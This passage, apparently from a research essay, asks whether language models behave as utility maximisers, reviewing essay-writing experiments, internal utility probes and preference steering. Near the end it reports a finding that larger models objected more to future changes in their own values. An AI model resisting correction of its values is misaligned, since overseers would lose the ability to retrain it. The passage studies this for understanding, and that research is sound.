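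If the models wanted these outcomes and thought that good work would help bring them about, they should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. They didn't, even though other changes to the prompt made a clear difference:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work with the change |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do the task well | 76.8% |
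| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility had no effect either, nor did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The appeal to do well improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best.

These results count strongly against the idea that the models' rankings motivate them in general. The models may still care about the outcomes but not have believed in the sponsor, or not have connected the quality of an essay with the money. Even then, we couldn't use the rankings to predict how models will respond to prompts of this kind.

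Models did write worse, however, when they were told that winning would fund a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The models may have been trying to prevent the harm, or the harmful words alone may have made them write worse. We could separate these explanations by telling models that the sponsor would fund the harmful cause unless their entry won. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better, while one only reacting to the words should still write worse.

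Other studies have found some connection between models' preferences and their behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models kept working depended on who would receive it. This is closer to what we would expect from an agent with preferences about outcomes, so we shouldn't generalise from the four writing tasks to everything a model does.

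Zhou and Ackerman also say that they couldn't afford to test the most advanced models. Their results for GPT-5.4 mini and the other six models they tested may not apply to systems that work towards a goal for hours at a time.

### Looking for utilities inside the models

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal numbers as the model read a description of the outcome. In larger models, the predicted utilities explained the model's choices almost as well as the fitted ones did. The network therefore contains information from which we can work out its preferences. But as with Leela, a probe alone can't show whether the network uses that information when it chooses.

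The same researchers changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, by training it to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens with varied backgrounds. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When asked open questions, it named the outcome with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before the training. This suggests that the new preferences carried over to open questions about as poorly as the old ones had. The results don't show how the model represents its new preferences, since the training could alter almost all of its parameters.

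A more precise method is to change only the numbers that seem to represent utility. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers asked the models to choose between tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe on 4,000 of them. The probe identifies a direction in the model's internal numbers, along which tasks with higher utilities lie further. They then tested three things:

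- whether the probe could predict the model's preferences among new tasks and in new contexts
- whether its reading for a task changed when the model's evaluation of the task changed
- whether moving the internal numbers along this direction changed the model's choices

They conclude that the direction represents how the model evaluates tasks. The third test matters most here because labels added after a choice, like those in the wrapped lamp program, would fail it.

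This is the best evidence so far for something like utilities inside a language model, but it doesn't show that the model is a utility maximiser in the mechanistic sense. The numbers might represent how suitable a task is for an assistant, or how harmful it seems, without depending on what would happen if the model carried it out. We could test this by keeping a task's description the same, changing what the model has learned about the task's results, and checking whether the number and the choice change together. We would also need to know whether the model compares these numbers for all its options before it answers.

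### What the models want

Interpretationists think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole, so we can decide what it wants without finding anything like a utility inside it. Dennett's intentional stance is one such view, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach to what ChatGPT wants. In contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

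For an interpretationist, a good interpretation has to explain the rest of the model's behaviour as well as its answers to questionnaires. If GPT-5.4 mini wants the outcomes at the top of its ranking, that explains its choices between "A" and "B", but we would also expect it to write better essays when such an outcome was at stake. If instead it wants to do what the user asks, and answers questions about preferences consistently, that explains the choices, the improvement when a prompt appeals for effort, and the lack of improvement when a prompt offers a reward. This interpretation needs some additions, such as an aversion to helping harmful causes, but it fits more of the evidence.

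These experiments support calling the models utility maximisers in the behavioural sense, but only on a narrow domain. The larger models in *Utility Engineering* and the seven newer ones come close to maximising a utility function over described outcomes when the choices are forced and the prompts are similar. GPT-3.5 did the same with bundles of goods, but only when the prompt gave the prices in the right form. The evidence for the mechanistic sense is partial and covers only two models choosing between tasks.

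Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion lower than smaller models did, but also objected more to future changes in their own values. Either finding would matter for predictions about power if the rankings guided what the models did. So far, though, a model's ranking of two policies lets us predict which one it will choose when asked, but not how hard it will work to bring that policy about.
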